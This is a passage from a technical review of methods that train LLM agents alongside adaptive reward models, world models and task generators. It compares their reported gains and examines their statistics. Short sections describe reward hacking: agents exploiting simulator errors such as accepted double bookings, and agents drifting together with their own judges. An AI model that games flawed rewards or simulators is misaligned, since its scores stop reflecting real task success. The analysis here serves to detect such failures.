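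The levels became harder, from empty grids to mazes with several locked doors, and from empty roads to traffic that brakes without warning. GPT-5.2 failed every time it had to write a policy for the hardest level in each setting without the intermediate ones. As older levels accumulated, the mixture held its success rate better than the latest policy. These results come from one representative run, because each run produces its own set of levels and averaging across them would mean little.

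Sygkounas and colleagues also tested the policies on standard levels that were not part of the game, with two runs. On three standard mazes, both the mixture and the latest policy alone succeeded every time. In a new town in the driving simulator, the mixture succeeded 71% of the time, the latest policy 62%, and an equal mixture of all policies 13%. The nine-point difference between the mixture and the latest policy could easily be chance with so few runs. The equal mixture's low success rate is more informative, because it shows that keeping old policies helps only if the weights are chosen well.

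### Reusing old tasks, or starting from none

All three of these systems create tasks, but a system can also follow an agent's ability by changing how often the agent sees existing tasks. Zong and colleagues distinguish these two approaches and trace the second to curriculum methods that gave more weight to tasks on which a learner was making progress. Reusing existing tasks is safer, since people have usually checked them already.

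*Role-Agent* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) combines this kind of selection with a single model that plays both the agent and the environment. After a failed rollout, the model acts as the environment, classifies the mistake and looks for earlier tasks on which the agent made a similar one. Those tasks then go back into the training set. In one ALFWorld rollout, the agent took the wrong apple out of the fridge, and the model classified the failure as "entity confusion", one of 11 categories into which it sorted all the ALFWorld failures. Grouping tasks by type of mistake can link ones that look quite different, such as heating an egg and cleaning a cup, if the agent mixes up objects in both.

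As the agent, the same model predicts what it will observe over the next few steps after each action. A simple comparison of texts scores each prediction between 0 and 1, and the scores increase the reward:

$$R_t = R_{\text{task}}(1 + R_{\text{pre}}).$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onward and $R_{\text{pre}}$ is the discounted sum of the prediction scores. If the task reward is 1 and the prediction score is 0.8, the action earns 1.8. If the rollout fails and earns no task reward, the total is zero however accurate the prediction was. The agent therefore can't earn reward from accurate predictions alone, but the predictions also provide no signal when every attempt at a task fails.

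Wang and colleagues compared Role-Agent with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken in the same state. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Role-Agent raised success from 86.7% to 90.9% on ALFWorld and from 65.0% to 71.9% on WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from 90.8% to 93.8% on ALFWorld and from 72.8% to 77.1% on WebShop. In the smaller model, removing task selection lowered success by 3.4 points on ALFWorld and 5.0 on WebShop, and removing the prediction reward reduced it by slightly less on each. The two roles together added about 5% to the computation. Longer predictions lowered success, to 75.6% on ALFWorld when the smaller model had to predict ten steps ahead.

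Bringing back failed tasks resembles the reward for failure that produced impossible mazes, but this pool contains only benchmark tasks designed to be solvable. At worst, the agent spends too many rollouts on tasks it can't yet solve. The fixed pool also limits the method, because an agent that has mastered every ALFWorld chore has no failed tasks left to retrieve.

Tool-R0 (Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, starts with no training tasks. One copy of a model writes tool-use tasks matched to the current ability of a second copy, which learns to solve them, so the supply of tasks never runs out. But without outside data, the generator also has to write the correct answers, and the agent's success rate can't show whether those answers are right. RLAnything, another system in the survey by Zong and colleagues, also rewrites its tasks during training, but it trains the model that scores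 the agent's work as well.

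## Adapting both: reward models and world models trained with the agent

A reward model learns to score steps, and a world model learns to predict an environment's replies, both from records of an agent at work. What they learn depends on how the agent behaved in those records. Suppose the calendar agent's reward model was trained on early rollouts, in which most mistakes were badly written tool calls. After some training, the agent writes every call correctly but sometimes moves a whole weekly series when the user asked about one meeting. The reward model's data contained no such mistakes, so it may well score the step as a good one. A world model has the same problem. If the early agent never edited a repeating event, the model's prediction of how the calendar would respond is only a guess.

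A fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the agent's behavior changes. Its errors do more damage than random noise, because reinforcement learning makes the agent repeat behavior that the model scores too highly. These are reasons to train the reward model along with the agent, an approach that predates language model agents. Zong and colleagues describe PEBBLE, a 2021 system that learned its reward model from comparisons between pairs of rollouts and rescored its stored rollouts whenever the reward model changed.

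### RLAnything: a reward model that learns from outcomes

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, adapt the agent, its reward model and its tasks in one loop. The reward model is a language model that reads a step, reasons about it, and votes +1 or −1, where −1 means an error or no progress. It votes $m = 3$ times on every step. Step $i$ of rollout $\tau$ then earns

$$R_{\tau_i} = O_\tau + \lambda\,\bar{S}_{\tau_i},$$

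where $O_\tau$ is 1 if the rollout succeeded and −1 if it failed, $\bar{S}_{\tau_i}$ is the average of the $m$ votes on the step, and $\lambda$ is normally 1. To get advantages, the method compares this reward across all rollouts of the same task at the same step number.

Suppose the calendar agent fails all eight attempts at a task. In one attempt, its first action lists Thursday's events and two of the three votes are positive, so the step gets a reward of $-1 + 1/3 \approx -0.67$. In the other seven, it lists Wednesday's events and all three votes are negative, so the step gets −2. Plain GRPO would learn nothing from this group, but standardizing these step rewards gives the Thursday step an advantage of about 2.65 and each Wednesday step about −0.38. In Self-Guide, the agent's own labels had this much influence over failed groups. RLAnything uses a separate model instead, although in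 the desktop experiments that model starts as a copy of the agent.

The reward model learns from the same rollouts. The $j$-th vote on a step, $S_{\tau_i,j}$, earns

$$R_{S_{\tau_i,j}} = R_{\tau_i} \cdot S_{\tau_i,j},$$

so a vote does well if its sign matches that of the step's total reward. In the example, the two positive votes on the Thursday step earn −0.67 and the negative vote earns +0.67. Training therefore pushes the reward model toward calling the step a mistake, even though listing Thursday was right. This evens out if the agent sometimes succeeds, because good first steps occur more often in successful rollouts, where positive votes earn the reward. If the agent never succeeds, nothing corrects it.

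### Why task difficulty matters to the reward model too

A reward model can get the highest reward by voting −1 on every step of a task that always ends in failure, or +1 on every step of a task that always ends in success. Its votes then don't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

Wang and colleagues make this precise with two probabilities. Let $p_+$ be the chance of a positive vote on a step from a successful rollout, $p_-$ the chance of a negative vote on a step from a failed one, and $\mu = p_+ + p_-$. A model that always votes −1 has $p_- = 1$ and $p_+ = 0$, so $\mu = 1$, the same as for a coin flip. A perfect model has $\mu = 2$. They show that the reward model's training objective is a weighted combination of $p_+$ and $p_-$, in which the weight on $p_+$ comes only from successful rollouts and the weight on $p_-$ only from failed ones. As the agent's success rate approaches 0% or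 100%, one of the weights vanishes. (The last line of the proof gives one of these limits the wrong way round, but the theorem itself states it correctly.)

Tasks of intermediate difficulty therefore help both models, and a third rule supplies them. When the agent's success rate on a task $q$ rises above 80%, a language model proposes a harder version $q'$, and when it falls below 20%, an easier one. The new version replaces the old if

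$$\begin{cases} 0.2 < \text{acc}(q') < \text{acc}(q) & \text{when } \text{acc}(q) > 0.8, \\ \text{acc}(q) < \text{acc}(q') < 0.8 & \text{when } \text{acc}(q) < 0.2, \end{cases}$$

where acc is the agent's measured success rate. Under either condition the agent must have solved the new task at least once, which keeps out impossible tasks as long as the verifier is right. Much stronger models solved between 94% and 97% of the accepted tasks in at least one of 16 attempts.

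The rewriting model, Qwen3-4B, uses a summary of the steps that received negative votes. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put a remote control in an armchair and always succeeded. The rewritten task asked for a credit card instead, and the house had only one, so the success rate fell to 25%. In a spreadsheet task that the agent always failed, the rewriting model added tips on setting up a pivot table, and the success rate rose from 0 to 12.5%. That looks like one success in eight attempts, which could be luck. If the agent's true success rate were 10% on both versions, it would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts at the new one.

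Changing the goal of a desktop task also requires a new program to check the result, which the system doesn't write. Wang and colleagues prepared alternative versions, with checking programs, for 47 of the 230 OSWorld training tasks. For the rest, the rewriting model can only reword the instruction, mostly by adding or removing hints.

With all three parts adapting, success rose from 39.0% to 60.2% on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 40.4% to 52.1% on OSWorld with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The OSWorld result calls for caution because the 230 "in-domain" test tasks seem to be the ones the agent trained on. OSWorld has 369 tasks, and the team held back the other 139, which come from different categories.

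### What three votes can guarantee

The first theorem in *RLAnything* concerns how often the average vote ranks a step from a successful rollout above a step from a failed one. If $\mu > 1$, this probability is at least

$$1 - e^{-m(\mu-1)^2/4},$$

which approaches 1 as the number of votes $m$ grows. But the experiments use three votes. Even for a perfect reward model, with $\mu = 2$, the bound is then only $1 - e^{-0.75}$, or about 53%. For a mediocre one with $\mu = 1.2$ it is about 3%, and raising it to 90% would take about 230 votes per step.

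The bound is very loose, so the reward model can be much better than it guarantees. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are both 0.6, which also gives $\mu = 1.2$, three independent votes rank the steps correctly 54% of the time, tie 28% of the time and get the order wrong 18% of the time. That is somewhat useful as a training signal, though the theorem doesn't show this. The theorem also assumes that votes are independent and equally likely to be right. Votes from one model share its misconceptions, so more votes won't help if the model always mistakes a certain kind of good step for a bad one.

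The practical support is therefore empirical and fairly modest. The reward model's accuracy at judging steps rose from 86.0% to 91.3% on OSWorld and from 47.0% to 56.4% on ALFWorld. Its accuracy at predicting outcomes rose from 55.2% to 60.4% on OSWorld and from 59.6% to 62.5% on ALFWorld. The reference labels for individual steps came from a stronger model's majority vote rather than from humans, though a second labeling model gave similar gains.

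These tests also don't show whether a fixed reward model would have failed on the trained agent's new behavior, which is the argument for training the two together. The reward model judged rollouts from the standard versions of the agent models, apparently before any of this training, so the results show only that it got better in general.

Wang and colleagues also found that an agent trained only on the finished reward model's votes did better than one trained only on outcomes. They suggest that this could allow training on tasks that have no checking program. However, the reward model had learned from verified outcomes, so the approach mostly reuses human-written checks rather than replacing them.

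### CoMAP: predicting the result before acting

*COMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model alongside an agent to help the agent notice mistakes before making them. At each step, the agent drafts an action, the world model predicts the next state, and the agent reads the prediction and keeps or revises the draft. For example, if the calendar agent drafts a booking for room 4 at eleven, the world model might predict an error because the room is taken until noon, and the agent could choose another room. The revision replaces the draft only if the agent rates a change as likely to be necessary, is confident in the new action, and has changed more than the wording.

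The step that the agent finally takes produces a real next state, which becomes training data for the world model. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p^{S}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}\right],$$

where $p^S$ is the world model's probability for the real next state $s_{t+1}$ and $\eta$ is 0.5. For the second term, the world model writes its own prediction. A teacher, which is a slowly updated average of the same model's weights, also sees the real next state and gives its probabilities for each token of that prediction. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$ measures the gap between the two. RSD used hindsight in much the same way, but to teach an agent which actions to take.

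The world model's predictions are unreliable early in training, so when its prediction of what an action will change differs from its teacher's, the agent receives the real next state instead. As the world model improves, the agent receives more predictions, which are all it will have at test time.

Liu and colleagues' description of CoMAP as a way for agents to improve without external rewards or verifiers fits its later phase better than the whole method. The agent first imitates expert demonstrations. To learn when to revise, it also needs comparisons made by returning the environment to an earlier state and playing out both the agent's draft and the expert's action to see which does better. This is possible in a simulator but usually not on a live website.

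The table gives average success over ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop and StableToolBench, a test of tool use. It also gives an F1 score for how well each world model predicted the facts that an action changed. All figures are percentages.

| Measure and method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Success: imitation of experts | 42.44 | 55.21 |
| Success: best method with a fixed world model | 51.52 | 69.53 |
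| Success: CoMAP | 60.15 | 72.11 |
| Prediction: ordinary fine-tuning | 44.91 | 57.26 |
| Prediction: training on the agent's own rollouts | 76.00 | 83.98 |
| Prediction: CoMAP | 85.40 | 90.29 |

The smaller model gains 8.6 points over the best fixed world model, and more than two-fifths of that gain comes from unseen ALFWorld tasks, one of the six test sets. The larger model gains 2.6 points. On seen ALFWorld tasks, it solves only four more tasks out of 140, and the paper doesn't report the number of runs, so this difference could be noise.

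The prediction scores support the argument about changing behavior more directly than anything in *RLAnything*. Most of the improvement comes from training on the agent's own rollouts, and distillation adds a further 6 to 9 points. When Liu and colleagues froze the world model after its initial training, its prediction score on ALFWorld fell by 26.9 points with the 4B model and 29.1 with the 8B model. Removing the predictions altogether lowered task success by 9.8 and 24.1 points respectively, so the agent clearly uses them. But they scored the frozen world model only on prediction, so how much task success the agent would lose with an outdated world model is still unknown.

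Reading predictions can also hurt performance. On ALFWorld, the agent revised 16% of drafts that would have succeeded, and half of those revisions turned a success into a failure. The equivalent figures for WebShop, 7% and 9%, can't both be right, since the second group is part of the first. Predicting further ahead made results worse. On ScienceWorld with the 4B model, success was 51.57% with one predicted step, 39.68% with five and 24.81% with ten, while the prediction score fell from 86.08% to 32.41%. Role-Agent's ten-step predictions had a similar effect.

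### Simulated websites and synthetic experience

CoMAP mainly uses its world model to check one action at a time. A world model can also stand in for the environment and produce whole rollouts.

In *WebEvolver*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on an agent's real browsing to create a world model, which predicts the next page, as a text outline, from the current page and an action. The agent, another copy of the same model, then attempted tasks it had failed on the real web, with the world model generating the pages for up to seven steps. Llama-3.3-70B judged which of these rollouts had succeeded, and the team added the successful ones to the real rollouts for a final round of training.

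On 473 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark, which uses live websites, the original model succeeded 32.98% of the time. One round of training on its own successful real rollouts raised this to 38.68%, and two more rounds added nothing. The model reached 42.49% with the simulated rollouts and 38.98% with synthetic rollouts made without a world model, so the simulated pages probably helped. On a second benchmark, with only 53 tasks, the gain over the original model was about two tasks. These figures are averages of two runs, with GPT-4o as the judge.

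Fang and colleagues also used the world model at test time to look two steps ahead from several candidate actions. This raised WebVoyager success to 51.37%, but GPT-4o chose among the candidates, so that figure depends on a stronger outside model.

The simulated pages were often poor. GPT-4o scored them 73% overall at one step ahead, 52% at two steps and about 45% from three steps on, yet the training rollouts ran for up to seven steps. Fang and colleagues argue that unrealistic pages do little harm, because the agent is learning to choose actions and doesn't need to predict pages accurately. The improvement on real sites supports this to some extent, but the argument wouldn't hold for a simulated page on which the wrong action works.

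DreamGym, introduced in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), also generates the rewards. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on recorded rollouts to reason about an action's effects, write the next state, and decide whether the task is complete. Before each prediction, the model retrieves similar past steps from a store that starts with real data and grows as the agent trains. When the agent solves a task about half the time, the same model writes variations on it. The store and the tasks adapt to the agent, but the model's weights appear to stay fixed after the initial training.

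The next table compares GRPO in the real environments, GRPO in DreamGym, and GRPO in DreamGym followed by a short period of training in the real environments. Each cell gives success rates in percent for Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in that order. A transition is one step of a rollout.

| Benchmark | 80,000 real transitions | DreamGym only | DreamGym, then 5,000 real transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
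| WebShop | 62.1 / 65.0 / 66.1 | 59.3 / 63.9 / 68.3 | 70.5 / 75.0 / 72.1 |
| ALFWorld | 65.3 / 70.9 / 79.8 | 62.1 / 66.3 / 71.0 | 65.0 / 75.9 / 82.4 |
| WebArena | 7.3 / 6.1 / 6.1 | 13.3 / 9.1 / 12.7 | 13.9 / 9.7 / 11.2 |

Training on synthetic experience alone roughly matches real training on WebShop and falls 3 to 9 points short on ALFWorld. Adding a little real training beats the long real run in eight of nine cases, which supports starting in simulation. WebArena, a set of realistic self-hosted websites, is a weaker comparison because the team could run only four real sessions at a time and the benchmark's checks sometimes scored results incorrectly. The paper's text claims success rates above 30% on WebArena, but its reported results range from 9.1% to 14.5%.

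Chen and colleagues list DreamGym's use of real data as zero, but they leave out the recordings that trained the simulator, which were 3,600 rollouts for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. At the roughly ten steps per rollout that the paper mentions, the recordings would contain 36,000 to 52,000 real transitions for each environment, about half as many as the real training used. Recordings take fewer resources than live training because a team can reuse them, and DreamGym still passed 50% on WebShop with only 10,000 transitions. But some of the WebArena recordings came from the best agents on its public leaderboard, so the simulator learned from better examples than the agent could have produced.

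Chen and colleagues also prove that an improvement in simulation carries over to the real environment if it exceeds a penalty for large policy updates plus a penalty for the simulator's errors. The second penalty is

$$2\left(\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_P$ are the largest errors in predicted rewards and next-state probabilities for any state and action, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and a worst-case next-state error of just 1%, the penalty is at least 396, but the total return can't exceed 100. So this guarantee, like RLAnything's, says little about realistic cases.

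### When the agent and its judge drift together

The worst case in that formula points to the general objection that an agent trained in a simulator learns to exploit the simulator's errors along with its accurate predictions. If a simulated calendar wrongly accepts double bookings, the agent will learn to make them. DreamGym then stores those rollouts and may retrieve them as examples when it predicts the next reply, which would reinforce the simulator's error.

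Retraining the simulator or judge doesn't automatically solve this, because the new training data comes from the same agent. A reward model that slightly favors long explanations will train the agent to write more of them, and soon most of the reward model's own training data will contain them. The agent's outputs could increasingly match what the reward model favors without the agent getting better at its tasks. CoVerRL, another system that Zong and colleagues describe, is more vulnerable to this than most because it has no correct answers to learn from. It trains its verifier on majority votes, so a common mistake can be treated as correct.

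An anchor protects against this by providing information that the agent's training can't change. In RLAnything, the anchor is the verified outcome. At $\lambda = 1$, the average vote lies between −1 and 1, so it can cancel the outcome but not outweigh it. When the votes on a step are split, training favors the side that matches the final result.

In one experiment on ALFWorld, Wang and colleagues weakened this anchor by setting $\lambda$ to 4 when training the reward model, so that two votes out of three could overrule the outcome. The reward model's accuracy rose from 55.5% to 57.4% at judging steps and fell from 62.4% to 60.2% at predicting outcomes. This fits the objection, but the change is small and may be noise. The method standardizes the reward across the three votes, which should cancel its size and leave only its sign. In that case, $\lambda = 1/4$ and $\lambda = 1$ would train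 the reward model identically. The reported step accuracies for those two settings differ by 3.7 points, so either the code differs from the described method or differences of this size arise by chance.

CoMAP's anchors are the real next states, which train the world model at every round, and the expert demonstrations, which the agent continues to imitate. The real states correct the world model's predictions of what an action does, but they don't show whether the action was a good choice. WebEvolver's anchors are weaker. It trains its world model on real pages, but it never checks on a real site whether a simulated rollout would have worked, and it judges success with the same model that the agent and the world model started from. DreamGym relies on its original recordings and a limit on the share of generated tasks. Its later period of real training is the most convincing of these anchors,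 because exploiting a flaw in the simulator earns no reward in the real environment.

None of these papers follows training long enough to rule out slow drift. RLAnything's agents trained for 200 or 240 steps, CoMAP ran for three rounds, and WebEvolver updated its world model twice. With an unrestricted teacher, RSD's agent collapsed only after round 7.

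## Does adapting both beat adapting one?

All the joint methods described so far beat the models they started from, but ordinary training on fixed tasks would do that too. To find out whether adapting both the policy and the environment is worth the extra effort, researchers have to compare it with adapting only one.

A fair comparison keeps the model, training data, number of rollouts and reward the same, and changes only whether each part adapts. It also needs all four combinations. If $Y_{11}$ is the score when both parts adapt, $Y_{10}$ and $Y_{01}$ are the scores when only one does, and $Y_{00}$ is the score when neither does, the interaction is

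$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

The interaction is the gain from adapting both the policy and the environment, minus the sum of the gains from adapting each alone. If two changes add 3 points each on their own and 6 points together, the interaction is zero. Adapting both is still best, but neither change increases the gain from the other, so separate teams could develop them. The usual argument for co-evolution makes the stronger claim that each change makes the other more useful, which requires a positive interaction.

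Each combination also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because two runs of the same method rarely end with the same score.

### SEAL's four combinations

The experiment in *SEAL* comes closest to this design, though it has only one training run per combination. After each rollout, SEAL uses fixed rules to label what went wrong at each turn, such as a missing tool call or a wrong final state. The labels determine which short hints the training interface adds in the next round, and they scale each rollout's weight in the current GRPO update by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The tasks, tools, reward and verifier never change, and the researchers remove the hints before testing.

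The experiment trains Qwen2.5-7B on 400 multi-turn BFCL v3 tasks and tests it on another 400. Either part can be adaptive or fixed. The table gives success rates in percent, with plain GRPO for comparison. The last row applies the interaction formula to each column.

| Interface | Weighting of rollouts | Average | Base | Missing tool | Missing detail | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
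| Original | None (plain GRPO) | 30.75 | 46 | 27 | 27 | 23 |
| Fixed | Uniform | 34.75 | 52 | 32 | 32 | 23 |
| Adaptive | Uniform | 34.50 | 49 | 34 | 31 | 24 |
| Fixed | By diagnosis | 35.50 | 50 | 35 | 32 | 25 |
| Adaptive | By diagnosis | 40.25 | 58 | 36 | 34 | 33 |
| Interaction | | +5.00 | +11 | −1 | +3 | +7 |

The interaction for the average is $40.25 - 35.50 - 34.50 + 34.75 = 5.00$ points. Compared with the fixed version, weighting by diagnosis alone adds 0.75 points, the adaptive interface alone lowers the average by 0.25, and using both adds 5.50. Nearly all the benefit of adaptation in this experiment therefore comes from the combination.

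The version with an adaptive interface and uniform weighting did no better than the fixed interface. Yet it counts as joint adaptation under this report's definitions, because the policy learns and the interface responds to the policy's failures. So SEAL's result supports only a narrow claim, that a responsive interface helps when the learning rule also uses the diagnosis.

The fixed version also beats plain GRPO by 4 points, so adaptation accounts for 5.5 of SEAL's total gain of 9.5 points. According to the appendix, the fixed version differs from plain GRPO in both its interface and its learning rule. Its tool descriptions mark required arguments and list allowed values, and its learning rule gives failures 1.5 times the weight of successes. With two successes in eight attempts, the advantages no longer cancel, because the negative ones total about 5.2 in magnitude and the positive ones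 about 3.5. The 4-point gain is therefore the combined effect of a clearer interface and a different learning rule. The appendix doesn't list which recovery hints, if any, the fixed interface includes.

### How much could be chance?

The standard error of a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent test tasks is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a success rate of about 35% on 400 tasks, that is 2.4 points. The interaction combines four such scores, so if their errors are independent, its standard error is twice as large, about 4.8 points. An interaction of 5.0 is therefore about one standard error from zero. If there were no true interaction, chance would still produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 30% of the time.

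This calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because all four agents took the same test. A task that is hard for one is probably hard for the others, so some of the error cancels. If the correlation between any two agents' results were 0.5, the standard error of the interaction would fall to 3.4 points. An interaction of 5 points would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the correlation were at least about 0.72. The team could calculate the actual correlation from its stored results for each task.

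It is also too optimistic because the 400 test tasks are 100 scenarios in four variants each, and an agent that misunderstands a scenario may fail all four. In the extreme case, where an agent always passes or fails all four variants together, the test contains only 100 independent tasks and every standard error doubles.

The single training runs are a bigger problem, because none of these figures include the variation between runs. If repeated runs of the same method had a standard deviation of 2 points, that alone would give the interaction a standard error of 4 points, and a larger test set wouldn't reduce it. The SEAL paper acknowledges that its estimate doesn't include this variation.

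Two details also make the interaction harder to explain. In the proposed mechanism, the adaptive interface helps the agent solve tasks it would otherwise always fail, which creates mixed groups for the weighting to act on. But ordinary GRPO learns from mixed groups too, so the adaptive interface should also have helped with uniform weighting. In a separate run with a slightly different setup, which the team logged in detail, the adaptive hints appeared in only 843 of 18,432 rollouts (4.6%). Hints in so few rollouts could still matter if they reached the right ones, but a 5-point effect would be surprising.

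The evidence for the total gain over plain GRPO is stronger. The 9.5-point difference is about 2.8 standard errors from zero if the scores are independent, and SEAL also beat plain GRPO by 4.75 points with Qwen2.5-3B and by 8.25 with ToolACE-2. Some part of SEAL probably helps, but it is much less clear that the adaptive part does.

### The margin over Environment Tuning

Environment Tuning is a natural comparison for SEAL because its designers set its stages and hints in advance. The SEAL team trained agents with both methods on the same 400 tasks.

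| Model | Plain GRPO | Environment Tuning | SEAL | SEAL's margin over Environment Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.25 | 11.50 | 14.00 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.75 | 37.00 | 40.25 | 3.25 |
| ToolACE-2-Llama-3.1-8B | 38.50 | 43.25 | 46.75 | 3.50 |

The 3.25-point margin has a standard error of about 3.4 points if the two scores are independent, so on its own it is very weak evidence of a real difference. The shared test tasks would again reduce that error, and variation between training runs would increase it. SEAL scored higher with all three models, which is somewhat more convincing, but if the two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win all three comparisons a quarter of the time.

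Even a reliable margin wouldn't isolate the effect of adaptation, because the methods also differ in their rewards, hints and task order. SEAL gets its score without partial credit or handwritten hints for each domain, so someone with a new set of tools might prefer it even if it performed no better.

Lu and colleagues' original Environment Tuning run got 36.92% with Qwen2.5-7B, almost the same as the 37.00% in the SEAL experiments. But their plain GRPO run reached only 17.42%, compared with 30.75% in the SEAL experiments, so Environment Tuning's advantage over plain GRPO is 19.5 points in their paper and 6.25 in the SEAL paper. The two setups differ in several ways, including their prompts and rewards, and even the untrained model scored 7% in one and 14% in the other. The 13-point difference between the two plain GRPO runs is larger than any of the gains from adaptation in this section.

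### Adding one part at a time

RLAnything trains a reward model along with the agent and also rewrites the tasks. To compare these parts, Wang and colleagues started with the untrained agent and made one more part adaptive at each step. They also applied the method to single-turn coding problems, where the reward model writes unit tests. All figures are success rates in percent.

| What changes during training | OSWorld | ALFWorld | LiveBench (code) | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
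|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4 | 39.0 | 31.3 | 26.9 | 21.2 |
| Agent | 48.3 | 51.1 | 38.8 | 31.4 | 25.8 |
| Agent and reward model | 49.6 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 31.7 | 26.5 |
| Agent, reward model and tasks | 52.1 | 60.2 | 43.2 | 34.1 | 27.3 |

Most of the gain comes from training the agent, which adds 7.9 of the 11.7 points on OSWorld, 12.1 of the 21.2 on ALFWorld, and between 62% and 75% of the gain in the coding tests. The agent-only version already uses votes from a fixed reward model, so it is stronger than GRPO with outcome rewards alone. The later rows therefore measure what adaptation adds to a fairly good fixed setup.

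Adapting the reward model and the tasks together adds 3.8 points on OSWorld (in steps of 1.3 and 2.5) and 9.1 on ALFWorld (4.5 and 4.6). Both steps improve every column, which would be unlikely from random error alone, although the three coding columns test the same trained models. The individual steps are small, though. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of up to about 4.7 points on OSWorld and 6 on ALFWorld, which has 140 test tasks. The team averaged three evaluations of each agent, which removes some of this error but can't replace repeated training.

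The sequence also can't show whether the adaptive parts help each other, because it doesn't include adaptive tasks with a fixed reward model. The published ALFWorld results are consistent with a zero, positive or negative interaction, depending on how that version would score. If it scored 55.7%, adapting the tasks would add 4.6 points whether or not the reward model adapted, and the interaction would be zero. If it scored 51.1%, adapting the tasks would help only alongside an adaptive reward model, and the interaction would be +4.6 points. If it scored 60.2%, adapting the reward model would add nothing once the tasks adapted, and the interaction would be −4.5 points.

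Another weakness of the OSWorld column is that its training and test tasks appear to overlap. If so, the column partly measures how well each method fits its training tasks, though this doesn't obviously favor one row over another, since all the trained agents had access to the same tasks. ALFWorld has separate training and test tasks, so its results are better evidence.

### Fixed and adaptive tasks

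Guo and colleagues compared GenEnv, which trains a task generator to aim for tasks the agent solves 50% of the time, with several alternatives. The most useful comparison is with GenEnv-Random, whose generator also writes new tasks in every epoch but is never trained, so the two versions differ in whether the generator learns from the agent's results. GenEnv's validation score was 0.458, which the paper reports as 12.3% higher than GenEnv-Random's. The gap is about 5 points if that figure is a relative improvement, or about 12 if it means percentage points.

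This is good evidence that difficulty matters, but it doesn't show that difficulty has to keep changing. The untrained generator's tasks were probably much too hard, since the agent solved few of them at the start. A generator adjusted once to suit the starting agent and then frozen might have produced much of the gain. GenEnv also beat a version that wrote all its tasks before training, but that version lacked both fresh tasks and a trained generator.

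Another comparison uses tasks written in advance by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. This version scored 0.438 with about 3.3 times as much data, while GenEnv scored 0.458. Guo and colleagues conclude that well-targeted tasks can beat a larger number of untargeted ones. A 2-point difference is too small to establish that without repeated runs, and the two versions also differ in which model wrote the tasks and when. Even a tie would be a good result for GenEnv in practice, because its generator is a 7-billion-parameter model.

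As in RLAnything, most of CoEvolve's gain comes from plain GRPO on fixed tasks. The rest can't all be credited to adaptation, because CoEvolve's agent also gets more tasks, which Qwen3-Max helps write. A closer control would have Qwen3-Max write the same number of tasks without seeing the agent's failures.

### What the published results have in common

Each experiment is small, so combining results from many papers could help. In an August 2026 survey, Zong and colleagues collected papers that compare an evolving counterpart with a fixed one, using the same underlying model and evaluation. The counterpart may be part of the environment or another agent, such as an attacker that tries to make a model misbehave. When a paper had several baselines, they rightly chose the one that differed from the evolving setup mainly in having a fixed counterpart. They found that co-evolution improved performance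 in most settings, but that the gains shrank as training went on.

The direction of these results is encouraging, but a team that proposes a co-evolving method is more likely to publish if the method does better. If a method had no effect, differences between scores had a standard error of 3.4 points, and only positive results were published, the average published gain would be about 2.7 points. That is close to several of the margins in this section, including the 2.5 points that adaptive tasks added to RLAnything on OSWorld.

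The evidence for the plateau is a chart of performance during training. Zong and colleagues rescaled each curve so that 0 is the starting score and 1 is the best score reached, then averaged the curves within each paper and across papers. Because of the rescaling, a gain of 1 point looks the same as a gain of 30. They also left out any curve that never rose above its starting point, so the chart can't show how often co-evolution fails. Most training flattens eventually, and without matching curves for fixed environments, the chart can't show whether co-evolution delays the plateau, as its supporters would expect.

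Zong and colleagues see the plateau as a reason to also let systems change the rules of their own evolution. That may be worth trying, but another adaptive part would make it even harder to tell which part produced a gain.

### Three readings and an experiment to decide between them

One argument for updating the policy alone is that ordinary training provides most of the improvement in RLAnything and CoEvolve. With SEAL, plain GRPO provides 16.75 of the 26.25 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained, but less than half of the gain for the other two models. The computation used for reward models and task generators might also be better used for more rollouts. This argument is weaker for SEAL, because its adaptive interface made a typical training step only 7% longer than plain GRPO.

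Supporters of adapting the environment alone will emphasize SEAL's fixed interface, which beat plain GRPO without responding to the agent. Making the interface responsive helped only when the learning rule changed too. Environment Tuning, which uses a preset series of stages, came within 3.5 points of SEAL on every model. On this reading, a careful designer can get most of the benefit of a better environment in advance.

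The case for adapting both is that it consistently scores higher. The fully adaptive version has the highest average in SEAL's experiment and the highest score in every column of RLAnything's table, and in GenEnv it outscores the version with an untrained generator. Supporters can also argue that short experiments understate the benefit, because fixed tasks and hints become less useful as the agent improves. In SEAL's training curves, plain GRPO peaked near step 60 and then declined, while the adaptive version kept improving. But those curves don't include training with the fixed interface, so its clearer tool descriptions alone might have prevented the decline.

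Together, the results make it likely that adaptation adds a few points to a good fixed setup. They don't establish that the agent and environment have to respond to each other to get those points.

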